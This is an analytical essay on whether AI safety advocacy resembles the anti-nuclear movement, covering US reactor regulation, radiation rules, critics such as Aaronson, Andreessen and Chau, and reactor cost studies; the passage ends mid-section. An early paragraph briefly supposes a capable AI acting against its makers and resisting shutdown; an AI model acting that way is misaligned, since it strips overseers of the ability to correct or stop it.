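# Will AI safety advocacy repeat the harms of the movement against nuclear power?

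## The charge and the nuclear history behind it

AI safety advocates seek rules, restraint or pauses in the development of artificial intelligence because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some critics compare them with the movement against nuclear power, whose campaigns against civilian reactors spread from about 1970 on. The critics say those campaigns helped stall a clean source of electricity, so the world burned more coal and gas. They expect AI safety advocates to do the same kind of harm by holding back a technology that would have saved lives.

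Advocates worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They point out that companies train more capable systems every year, and that nobody has a reliable way to make these systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A system better than people at planning, research and persuasion might act against its makers and resist being switched off. Many advocates also worry that people will use AI to design a pathogen or attack computer networks. In 2023 hundreds of AI and policy experts signed the Statement on AI Risk, which put controlling AI on a level with preventing nuclear war. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence* discusses this comparison.

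AI safety advocates ask for very different things. The mildest demand is for disclosure laws, which oblige frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some advocates want outside audits, or a requirement that companies obtain a licence before releasing a powerful model. The sceptical essay *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has invoked the nuclear practice of licensing. The strongest demand is for a pause, a halt by law or agreement to the training of more capable models. A disclosure law could hardly impose the same burden as a ban on training, so it matters which demand a critic has in mind.

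### Civilian reactors, 1954 to 2023

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power in the United States to private companies. For the next twenty years one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and supervision of civilian reactors in 1975. According to the NRC's own history of the period, the AEC was more eager to get plants built than to settle every safety question first. Utilities were still reluctant to build. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover. In 1962 the country had only 14 power reactors running or under construction, and they were still far from competitive with fossil fuels.

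The boom began in 1963, when General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Its rival Westinghouse soon offered similar terms. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars this way before they stopped, but utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of all the generating capacity they bought. Worry about coal smoke also helped to sell reactors. One leading environmentalist said in 1967 that "most conservationists may welcome the coming of nuclear plants". Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, so the average wait for a construction permit rose from one year to more than eighteen months.

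Local protests had already helped to stop two projects in 1963 and 1964, one in the middle of New York City and one at Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault. Organised national opposition grew between about 1969 and 1971, out of disputes over the warm water that plants discharged into rivers, the radiation they released in normal operation, and the cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. The AEC made the dispute over emergency cooling worse by trying to keep a test result quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In the tests, held in Idaho, researchers let the water escape from a nine-inch mock core and then injected emergency coolant, about 90 percent of which ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was hardly conclusive. But when the news came out, the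 Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, won wide publicity for its criticisms.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had failed to apply a new law on environmental reviews. According to Reason's *How We Screwed Up Nuclear Power*, the agency then suspended all reactor licensing for 18 months while it wrote new rules.

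Congress broke up the AEC in 1974. Critics had long complained that an agency that promoted reactors could not be trusted to regulate them. President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, also asked for a new agency, partly because he hoped to license plants faster. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) traces how new civic groups and politicians ended the industry's comfortable alliance with its regulators during these years, well before any famous accident, and suggests that this made American plants safer.

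On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped, and two decades of health studies found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. Still, about 144,000 people left the area, and the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 and tightened its rules on operator training and evacuation plans. Utilities had placed their last orders for reactors in 1978, and during the 1980s the NRC licensed more than 40 that were already on the way, so it is not quite right to date the end of nuclear power in America to the accident, as people often do.

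On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which the operators had turned off its safety systems. The reactor had no containment building, and radioactive material spread across parts of the Soviet Union and Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In September 2007 a company applied to build a new reactor in the United States, the first such application in almost three decades (Davis 2011, *Prospects for Nuclear Power*). Proposals for 24 reactors followed within about a year.

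In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The largest political effect was in Germany, where reactors supplied about a fifth of the electricity. The German movement had begun with local resistance to a plant at Wyhl and grown into national organisations, including the Green Party. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, but after Fukushima and mass protests it set 2022 as the deadline for closing the reactors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures to April 2023.

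By contrast, the French government responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a huge reactor-building programme, which it announced without public or parliamentary debate. Reactors came to supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. France also had large anti-nuclear protests, but they achieved much less.

### The radiation rules

Much of the dispute over nuclear regulation is about very small doses of radiation. Large doses cause cancer, but it is hard to tell whether small ones do, because about 20 percent of Americans die of cancer anyway and a few extra cases are hard to detect. The linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose, however small, adds to cancer risk in proportion to its size, drawing a straight line from the known harm at high doses down to zero.

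A flight across the United States gives a passenger a radiation dose of about 3.5 millirem, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. The NRC calculates that 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as the NRC's model assumes, one cross-country flight a year would add about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small for a health study to detect. When the NRC wrote the model into its current standards in 1991, it conceded that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established". It adopted the model as a matter of policy because it lacked convincing evidence of a safe threshold.

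ALARA follows from that line. If every dose carries some risk, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The public limit in the United States is 100 millirem a year above background, while the ALARA objective for the wastewater a nuclear plant releases is 3 millirem a year.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conceded that people had often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It proposed to remove from its rules the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). It would keep the dose limits and the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, for which it found no ready replacement. Under the proposal, an operator whose plant exposes the public to less than 25 millirem a year would not have to reduce that exposure further. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes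 to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that no level of exposure is safe. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for 17 February 2027.

Critics of nuclear regulation see ALARA as the main cause of a regulatory ratchet, in which safety rules tend to tighten after each alarm and seldom loosen. An episode from 1969 to 1971 illustrates this. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, warned that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, an extra 17,000 people a year would get cancer, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought the real risk was far smaller. The AEC had set its limit for an imaginary person standing at the plant's fence day and night, and in 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of what the rules allowed in liquids and less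 than 1 percent of what they allowed in gases. The AEC nonetheless proposed in June 1971 to cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public and undercut the agency's critics. Many of those critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

In a book on the failure of nuclear power, summarised by Jason Crawford (2021), Jack Devanney argues that ALARA tied the cost of nuclear power to the cost of coal. When fossil fuel prices soared in the 1970s, nuclear plants could afford more protection, so regulators could reasonably ask for it. Coal got cheaper after 1980, but the requirements stayed. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* even calls ALARA the ratchet that makes nuclear power unaffordable.

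The NRC has not always tightened its radiation rules. In 1991 it kept the limit for workers at 5,000 millirem a year, although the international commission whose advice it usually followed had cut its own recommendation to an average of 2,000. The NRC's 2026 proposal would loosen the rules, but it took a presidential order to produce it; in 2021 the agency had refused petitions to drop ALARA. The NRC expects the change to save the industry about $9.53 million a year, while a single new plant can cost more than $30 billion. The small size of the expected savings weakens the strongest claims about ALARA, even though the estimate leaves out the cost of any extra caution designers built into plants decades ago.

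### Reactors and weapons

The movements against nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons are easy to confuse, partly because of their early history. The same agency was responsible for both technologies. In the 1950s, American, Soviet and British bomb tests spread radioactive fallout far from the test sites, and in the public debate that followed, people learned to worry about small doses of radiation from any source. According to the NRC's history, the first widespread objections to reactors came after that debate. Reactors can also bring a country closer to building a bomb, which is a real reason to worry about their spread, but AI Impacts notes that this cannot explain resistance to reactors in countries that could already build a bomb.

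Disarmament campaigners wanted governments to stop testing bombs and give them up, while opponents of reactors wanted utilities to stop building power stations. Only the campaign against reactors could have reduced the supply of electricity, so the charge against AI safety advocates has to rest on that campaign alone. The two sides of the AI debate often use different nuclear comparisons. The Statement on AI Risk invokes nuclear war, and critics respond by citing the opposition to power stations.

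### The charge in five steps

Written out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Activists, working through regulation, stopped the building of new reactors.
2. Fossil fuels filled the gap, killed people through air pollution and warmed the climate. (AI Impacts cite estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from natural gas and 0.03 from nuclear power.)
3. AI safety advocacy is the same kind of movement, warning of the same kind of danger.
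4. It will therefore produce the same kind of regulation.
5. The benefits lost will exceed the harm avoided.

A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. If utilities gave up on reactors because of cost overruns that protesters didn't cause, step 2 could still be true, and terrible, but the campaigners wouldn't be to blame for it. Even if the whole nuclear story is correct, an AI safety advocate could still deny step 3 by arguing that people were able to learn even from Chernobyl, whereas human extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

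People who have thought about the comparison hold mixed positions. AI Impacts put the American loss at tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year, but say they are uncertain whether activists drove up the cost of reactors on purpose or the NRC simply had no incentive to see new ones built. Trevor Klee, in an essay for a forecasting prize, predicted that a well-publicised AI accident would lead to regulation, as Three Mile Island did, and that this regulation would delay the most advanced systems by decades. His prediction is almost identical to step 4. But Klee also considers such systems dangerous, and hopes the accident will lead to proper safeguards while development continues.

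## The argument as critics of AI safety make it

Few critics set out all five steps. Most take a single lesson from nuclear power, not always the same one, and leave the reader to fill in the rest. Scott Aaronson thinks the campaigners were too sure of themselves, Marc Andreessen blames the principle they followed, and Brian Chau blames the agency that resulted from the fight. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

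### Aaronson on certainty

Aaronson is a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing. In the summer of 2022 he also began working with OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text. The following February, Microsoft released a chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him, and people wrote to Aaronson that OpenAI and its rivals were gambling with the future of humanity and should stop. He answered them that month in *Should GPT exist?*

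Aaronson wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s "felt absolutely sure" they were doing the right thing, and that he had never read of one with "a smidgen of doubt". They thought they were preventing meltdowns, poisoned soil and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, they drove up the cost of reactors with bureaucracy, on the principle that any reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. (Devanney makes the same complaint about ALARA.) Aaronson argues that the world then relied more on fossil fuels, and that the activists therefore helped cause the climate crisis.

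Aaronson does not conclude from this that AI is safe. He immediately allows for "another twist in the story", in which the warming from fossil fuels may be all that prevents an ice age, so that the activists saved civilisation after all. He does not seem to think this likely. He uses it to show that nobody can be confident how a technology will be judged in the end, and he gives this as his reason for refusing to endorse any detailed forecast about AI, whether of utopia or extinction.

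Aaronson states steps 1 and 2 as settled history, but he needs only a small part of step 3, the claim that people who want to shut AI down are as confident as the anti-nuclear campaigners were. He makes no prediction about regulation. His other reasons for leaving the chatbots alone don't involve nuclear power. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. Governments would need force to keep people from using a technology they wanted, as they do in the war on drugs. And if advocates called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening to them.

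Aaronson's evidence about the activists' state of mind is thin, since it consists of what he happens to have read. Conservationists had not always been sure. As late as 1967, one of their leaders expected most of them to welcome nuclear plants. A commenter on the post suggested that most activists at the time must have thought oil was about to run out, so they couldn't have foreseen decades more of burning it. That would partly excuse them, but it would also support Aaronson's argument, because they would have been confidently wrong about oil too.

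The bigger difficulty is that ignorance about the future weakens the case on both sides. If people can't predict far ahead, a company that trains a more capable model can't know that it will be safe, and an advocate could take this as a reason to wait. Aaronson takes it as a reason to "hold our fire" until we learn more, partly out of curiosity. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for humanity learning the answers to all its greatest questions, and says his own "might be as high as 0.02".

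With about eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction comes to an expected 160 million deaths. Yet 2 percent is also a ceiling, and many people who worry about AI think the true risk is far above it. One of the first commenters told Aaronson that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30 percent, so by his own standard he should want to stop. Aaronson gives no estimate of the risk in the post. The nuclear history can't supply one, and a reader who agrees with every word of it could still come down on either side, depending on that missing number. (The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson that a gambler should never stake everything at once, however good the odds.)

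### Andreessen on the precautionary principle

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) makes the argument without Aaronson's hesitation. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had existed "a form of murder".

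Andreessen discusses nuclear power in a list of enemies, most of which are ideas. One is the precautionary principle, which holds that a possible grave harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. He says people invented it to keep reactors from spreading, and he thinks this may be "the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" since he was born. He also lists "existential risk" as one name for what he considers a sixty-year campaign against technology. If the same principle underlies both the opposition to reactors and the worry about AI, step 3 of his argument follows.

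The murder charge depends almost entirely on step 5. The charge holds only if slowing AI causes more deaths than it prevents, and the manifesto contains no estimate of either number. Andreessen counts the patients whom a delayed AI would have cured but leaves out anyone who might be killed by AI developed in a hurry. By the same reasoning, a developer who released a dangerous model would be guilty of the deaths that a delay would have prevented.

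His version barely uses step 2. He remarks that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago "even without nuclear power". The remark is odd, because the United States gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from reactors, and it makes the unbuilt reactors seem a smaller loss to the climate than Aaronson believes they were.

His history of the precautionary principle is wrong. The principle (*Vorsorgeprinzip*) grew out of West German environmental law, and its early focus was air and water pollution. The federal government made precaution part of its environmental programme in the early 1970s, and parliament wrote it into a clean-air law in 1974. American utilities placed their last orders for reactors in 1978, before the principle spread to international agreements in the 1980s, beginning with the protection of the North Sea. Governments adopted a version of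 it at the Rio summit in 1992.

Andreessen might reply that the precautionary attitude is older than the term. He would have a point, since the NRC's linear no-threshold model is a form of precautionary reasoning. But then he is criticising only one strand of reactor regulation, and the small savings that the NRC expects from dropping ALARA don't suggest a civilisational catastrophe.

Andreessen also says that Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The axis of US decline*, attributes the same target to a plan that the Atomic Energy Commission drew up in the 1960s. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, counts 30 plants operating at the end of 1972, 55 under construction and a little over 80 planned or on order. Together these make up about a sixth of the target, so it would be a mistake to count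 the other five-sixths as reactors that activists stopped.

### Chau on the law of 1974

Chau, who writes the newsletter *From the New World*, compares the two movements in *The Enemies of Progress*. He describes "well-funded activists with a pseudo-religious fervor" who destroy a young science with imaginary doomsday scenarios. The description reads as if it were about AI safety advocates, until he reveals that he means the anti-nuclear movement. In his account, that movement used apocalyptic rhetoric to get the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 through Congress, and promised that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission would provide sensible guardrails. He says the country instead got "a de-facto ban on nuclear energy for 50 years".

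Andreessen says his enemies are "not bad people", but Chau says that anyone who considers progress a moral good must accept that some people are "a fundamental moral evil". Chau's practical advice is milder. He wants AI researchers to defend their industry in politics, because he thinks the nuclear physicists of the 1970s lost by failing to defend theirs. He thinks laws on energy permits, discrimination and copyright are already slowing AI researchers down.

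Chau relies on steps 1 and 4 more than the other two writers do, and his version is the one that should worry supporters of modest rules. Andreessen objects to slowing AI, and a disclosure law may hardly slow it. But Chau argues that a safety law that looks reasonable can become a prohibition after it passes, whatever its supporters intended. Matthew Barnett has described other ways modest measures might lead to an indefinite pause. Chau also needs step 3, which one of his readers disputed in the comments. The reader argued that the "dangerous fringe" that wants to slow AI includes pioneers of the field.

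Chau's account of the 1974 act leaves out Nixon, who hoped that a new agency would license plants faster, and the word "ban" is wrong because reactors kept opening. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*, a column that takes Chau's side, cites a total of 112 reactors by 1990. If 30 were operating at the end of 1972, the country added about 80 in eighteen years, and the NRC was in charge for fifteen of those years. It licensed more than 40 in the 1980s alone.

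Chau's argument would be stronger if it were about new projects. Utilities had ordered nearly all of those plants by the time the NRC was a few years old, and the orders stopped after 1978. Kratsios says that in the thirty years up to April 2025 the United States built only three commercial reactors and closed ten. Even so, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and both are now running. Pethokoukis reports that in March 2026 it gave TerraPower a permit to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming. New projects therefore did stop for about three decades, but the halt was not a ban and did not last fifty years.

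It is also unclear how much the NRC contributed to the halt. No company applied to build a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2007, so for most of the halt the agency had no application to refuse. Chau could answer that companies stayed away because they knew what an application would involve. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios on the One Year Anniversary* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech about President Trump's nuclear orders of May 2025, offers some support for this. Kratsios says that before those orders, the NRC took 48 to 60 months to issue a combined licence to build and operate a plant, and its review of a new reactor took more than 20,000 hours on average. These figures show that licensing was slow, but not that a faster agency would have attracted buyers, which depends on what reactors cost and why.

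Kratsios (2025) makes a similar mistake with dates in *Trump Unleashes US Nuclear Renaissance with Bold Executive Orders*, where he writes that America built more than a hundred reactors in the 25 years after 1953, which would mean by 1978. By his own count, only 85 plants were running or under construction at the end of 1972, and a plant that was still only planned then could hardly have been finished six years later. The error matters because it places the whole boom in the years before the NRC had done much, which makes the new agency seem to arrive just as construction ends.

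### From 2025 to the autumn of 2026

By 2025 a version of the charge had become part of the American government's case for deregulation. In his speech that April, Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the well-meant rules of the 1970s "became an ever-tightening ratchet" that held back energy and then made it harder to build anything. "Stagnation was a choice," he said. He asked for lighter rules on new technology, with energy and transport as his examples, and spoke of AI as something for the government to fund and help export. He did not mention AI safety advocates, though his listeners could easily connect the argument to them.

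Vice President JD Vance had been blunter in Paris two months earlier, when he warned that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. His warning is step 4 of the argument without the nuclear history. The same article describes officials reconsidering their position in 2026, after a new frontier model appeared. Some of the most powerful people who had used the argument became less sure of its conclusion once they had seen what the models could do.

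Among investors, Andreessen has hardly changed his position. On January 1, 2026, a16z reposted a podcast in which he and Horowitz discuss the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). That June, he argued in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation.

Chau's ban applied in only one country, but Peter Thiel, another technology investor, fears that one country's caution could bind everyone and leave no place to try anything else. In a 2025 interview that The New World quotes, he said that the NRC "effectively regulates nuclear power plants all over the world", because other countries defer to American regulators. Fortune (2026) describes an essay in which he takes this fear much further and imagines an Antichrist who wins power by talking about safety, global coordination and existential risk.

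France and China are evidence against Thiel's claim about the NRC. France built most of its reactors while the American industry was stalling. The *Washington Examiner* column says the United States "deliberately ceded nuclear energy dominance to China", which couldn't have happened if American regulators had controlled what China built.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and think delay leads to deaths, are also active in electoral and legislative politics. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht describes the operatives they employ as still fighting "yesterday's battles" against the doomers by seeking broad exemptions from regulation and trying to defeat state bills only loosely connected to safety. This is good evidence of a campaign against the kind of law Chau warns about, but it doesn't show that the campaigners argue by comparing AI to nuclear power.

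The columnists who argue from nuclear power in 2026 are mostly writing about data centres. The *Washington Examiner* column responds to proposals in Congress for a federal moratorium on new ones. The columnist thinks the country is repeating what it did to nuclear power, and suspects that Chinese influence campaigns are encouraging the opposition. Pethokoukis goes further and says that "the same activists" now oppose data centres, AI and nuclear power.

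His own evidence for this is mixed. Greenpeace USA was among about two hundred environmental groups that signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres. But the Sierra Club, which he quotes as "unequivocally opposed to nuclear energy", did not sign it, though it raises many concerns about data centres on its website. Many people who object to a data centre are worried about their electricity bill or water supply, and may not be thinking about existential risk.

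Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combine the two causes in a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, citing both lost jobs and an AI that "destroys the planet." Critics who compare this bill with the campaign against nuclear reactors have some basis, since both try to stop construction. The comparison is much weaker for a law that requires companies to publish their safety plans.

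Data centres have become customers for nuclear power. Pethokoukis points out that Constellation Energy is restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft. Google, Amazon and Meta have signed deals with companies that design small reactors. Flanakin (2026), in *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks*, treats opposition to nuclear power and opposition to AI as obstacles to the same revival. These writers see the old campaign against nuclear power as more than a historical warning, because they think stopping a data centre today may also stop a reactor.

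Air pollution and the climate, meanwhile, have faded from the argument. For Aaronson the warming planet was the whole point of the story. Kratsios talks about energy prices and national decline, and the *Washington Examiner* column about losing to China. Erickson (2026), in *AI CEOs are their own worst enemy*, blames environmentalists and regulators for blocking nuclear power, but in the same sentence he blames them for tearing down coal-fired plants. Someone who regrets the loss of coal plants can't very well make step 2 the centre of his complaint. (For the campaign against data centres, Erickson's chosen comparison is the one against fracking.)

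In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and told CBS News that its speed was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommended the nuclear freeze movement as a model for taming AI. That movement, which peaked in the early 1980s, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear weapons.

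Several critics who wrote that autumn argued from something other than nuclear power. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, drew his comparison from the pandemic. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. When a campaign to halt AI development modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement, Rothman (2026) responded in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* by arguing from the freeze as well. The article's summary cites Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

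The Washington Free Beacon's summer editorial, *The Perils of Pausing AI*, makes a longer case against a pause, also by comparison with nuclear weapons. Five countries had a recognised nuclear arsenal when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and four more have built one since. According to the editorial, the number isn't higher because American allies trusted the United States to defend them. On this view, a treaty on AI would do no better, and a country that paused alone would fall behind.

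This is nearly the opposite of the charge about nuclear power. Aaronson, Andreessen and Chau fear that restraint will work and deprive the world of a technology it needs. The *Free Beacon* expects restraint to fail because rivals will carry on. A critic can hold both views only by saying that a pause would bind the United States and nobody else. The *Washington Examiner* columnist says roughly this, writing that America can regulate its own data centres, "but we cannot declare a global timeout". The world would then still get AI from China, however, and the people Andreessen expects AI to save might be saved anyway.

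## Construction records: what stopped new reactors

The charge begins with the claim that activists used regulation to stop the building of new reactors. American utilities ordered more than 200 reactors and never finished about half of them, according to *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International. The finished reactors cost almost three times the original estimate on average. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power mostly agree that rising costs ended the orders, but they disagree about why costs rose. The builders' accounts and licensing files settle some of that dispute.

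### How delay adds to the bill

Researchers often compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and no interest built up. In practice, a utility borrows for years before the plant earns anything, and interest builds up on the debt until the plant opens.

Suppose a plant has an overnight cost C of $1,000 million and takes T years to build. The utility borrows an equal share of C at the start of each year, at an interest rate r. By opening day it owes

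(C / T) × [(1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᵀ].

The table shows this debt in millions of dollars. In the last column, the builders finish in five years but the plant then stands idle for three more, perhaps waiting for a licence.

| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 10 years | Built in 5 years, idle for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,160 | 1,321 | 1,343 |
| 10% | 1,343 | 1,753 | 1,788 |
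| 15% | 1,551 | 2,335 | 2,358 |

At a 10 percent interest rate, doubling the construction time raises the interest from $343 million to $753 million for the same plant. Delay costs most at the end, when the utility has already borrowed the whole sum, so three idle years after construction cost slightly more than five extra years of building.

In the 1970s, American utilities faced both longer construction times and higher interest rates. According to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. Some of that interest only compensated lenders for inflation, so the real burden grew less than these shares suggest.

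### Costs in seven countries

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors, 58 percent of all those ever built, in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. The researchers found that the United States was an outlier, with costs rising much more slowly in many other countries. In South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors, costs fell continuously. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

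This helps the critics of AI safety. If reactors don't inherently get more expensive, something about the United States must have made them so, and regulation is an obvious candidate. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus dates the problem to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when about a third of the American fleet was under construction. He says delays and costs at those plants soared.

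Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, reject almost all of this. They point out that in the study's own graphs, costs rose from about 1970 onward in every country except South Korea. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. The early American reactors whose costs fell were mostly small demonstration plants, some of only tens of megawatts, so they are weak evidence about plants of 1,000 megawatts. For France, the study relied on a government audit that left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Adding those costs and the interest reported by the French utility raises the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

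The critics also complained that nobody could check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had confused how actual costs changed over time with how far they exceeded the estimates. The distinction is fair, since a plant can go badly over budget and still cost less than the one before it. However, the graphs still show costs rising in six of the seven countries.

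The objection about interest matters most to the charge against activists. A study that excludes interest misses much of the harm done by delay, including any delay protesters caused. If the full costs were available for all seven countries, they might make nuclear power look worse and its opponents look more responsible for that.

France is the best test of whether reactor costs rise without much interference from opponents. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) covers the 58 reactors of the main French programme, which the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built to standard designs under stable safety rules. The real cost per kilowatt of capacity still more than tripled between the first series of reactors and the last, and average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126.

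Grubler blames this mainly on design changes. EDF at first built American designs under licence and made its engineers save their improvements for the next series. Later it gave way to demands for more French components and then for an entirely French reactor. The French design put hot and cold pipes too close together, which eventually caused a serious leak, and its digital control system also gave trouble. EDF had also expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, but they were harder to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite other research that found costs in France fell when the same firm built the same model several times, which fits Grubler's explanation.

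French costs still rose more slowly than American ones. Grubler quotes an estimate that costs rose 4.4 percent a year above inflation in France between 1974 and 1984, compared with 10 to 15 percent in Germany and especially the United States. Activists could have caused some of that gap, but American utilities were also much smaller than EDF and had fewer in-house engineers.

### What drove American costs

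Eash-Gates and colleagues studied American plants to find out why costs rose. Planners usually expect the cost of a reactor to fall by 1 to 10 percent each time total capacity doubles, because builders learn. In the records of 107 American plants, cost instead more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Repeating a design did not help, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs the researchers examined.

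The researchers then divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings, produced 72 percent of the increase. The Department of Energy, which compiled the figures, gave many reasons, including the growing number of safety rules, how plant owners and designers reacted to them, rework, managers' worries about inspections, and low morale. It did not say how much each contributed, and most of them involve both regulation and how companies coped with it.

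The researchers could estimate how much each cause contributed to the rising cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on the site, another 30 percent or so to research and design changes, and the remaining 40 percent to a decline in workers' performance that no rule had required. In a survey at six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management that left them without tools or materials or put crews from different trades in each other's way.

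This result is only limited evidence that regulation caused a third of the cost increase, although people often cite it as showing that. The direct cost of a containment building is only 3 or 4 percent of the cost of a plant. About 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when utilities had ordered no reactors for almost a decade. Most of it came from a new Westinghouse design with a steel shell five times as thick. For the 1970s and 1980s, regulation's share may be higher than 30 percent, because the researchers counted some of the slowdown caused by the NRC's quality standards under research and design.

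The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blames regulation for much more in a chapter that a blog reposted as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). He writes that large plants completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size completed in 1983 cost $1.7 billion. Consumer prices little more than doubled over that period. Between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel in a plant by 41 percent and the length of its piping by 50 percent.

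In his account, the worst damage came from rules that changed while a plant was under construction. Builders had to fit new equipment inside existing walls and sometimes chip out concrete. A supervisor who would once have moved a pipe a few inches to clear a valve now had to wait, perhaps for hours, while engineers at the home office recalculated the effects of vibration and earthquakes and the pipefitters stood idle. AI Impacts also considers such changes especially harmful.

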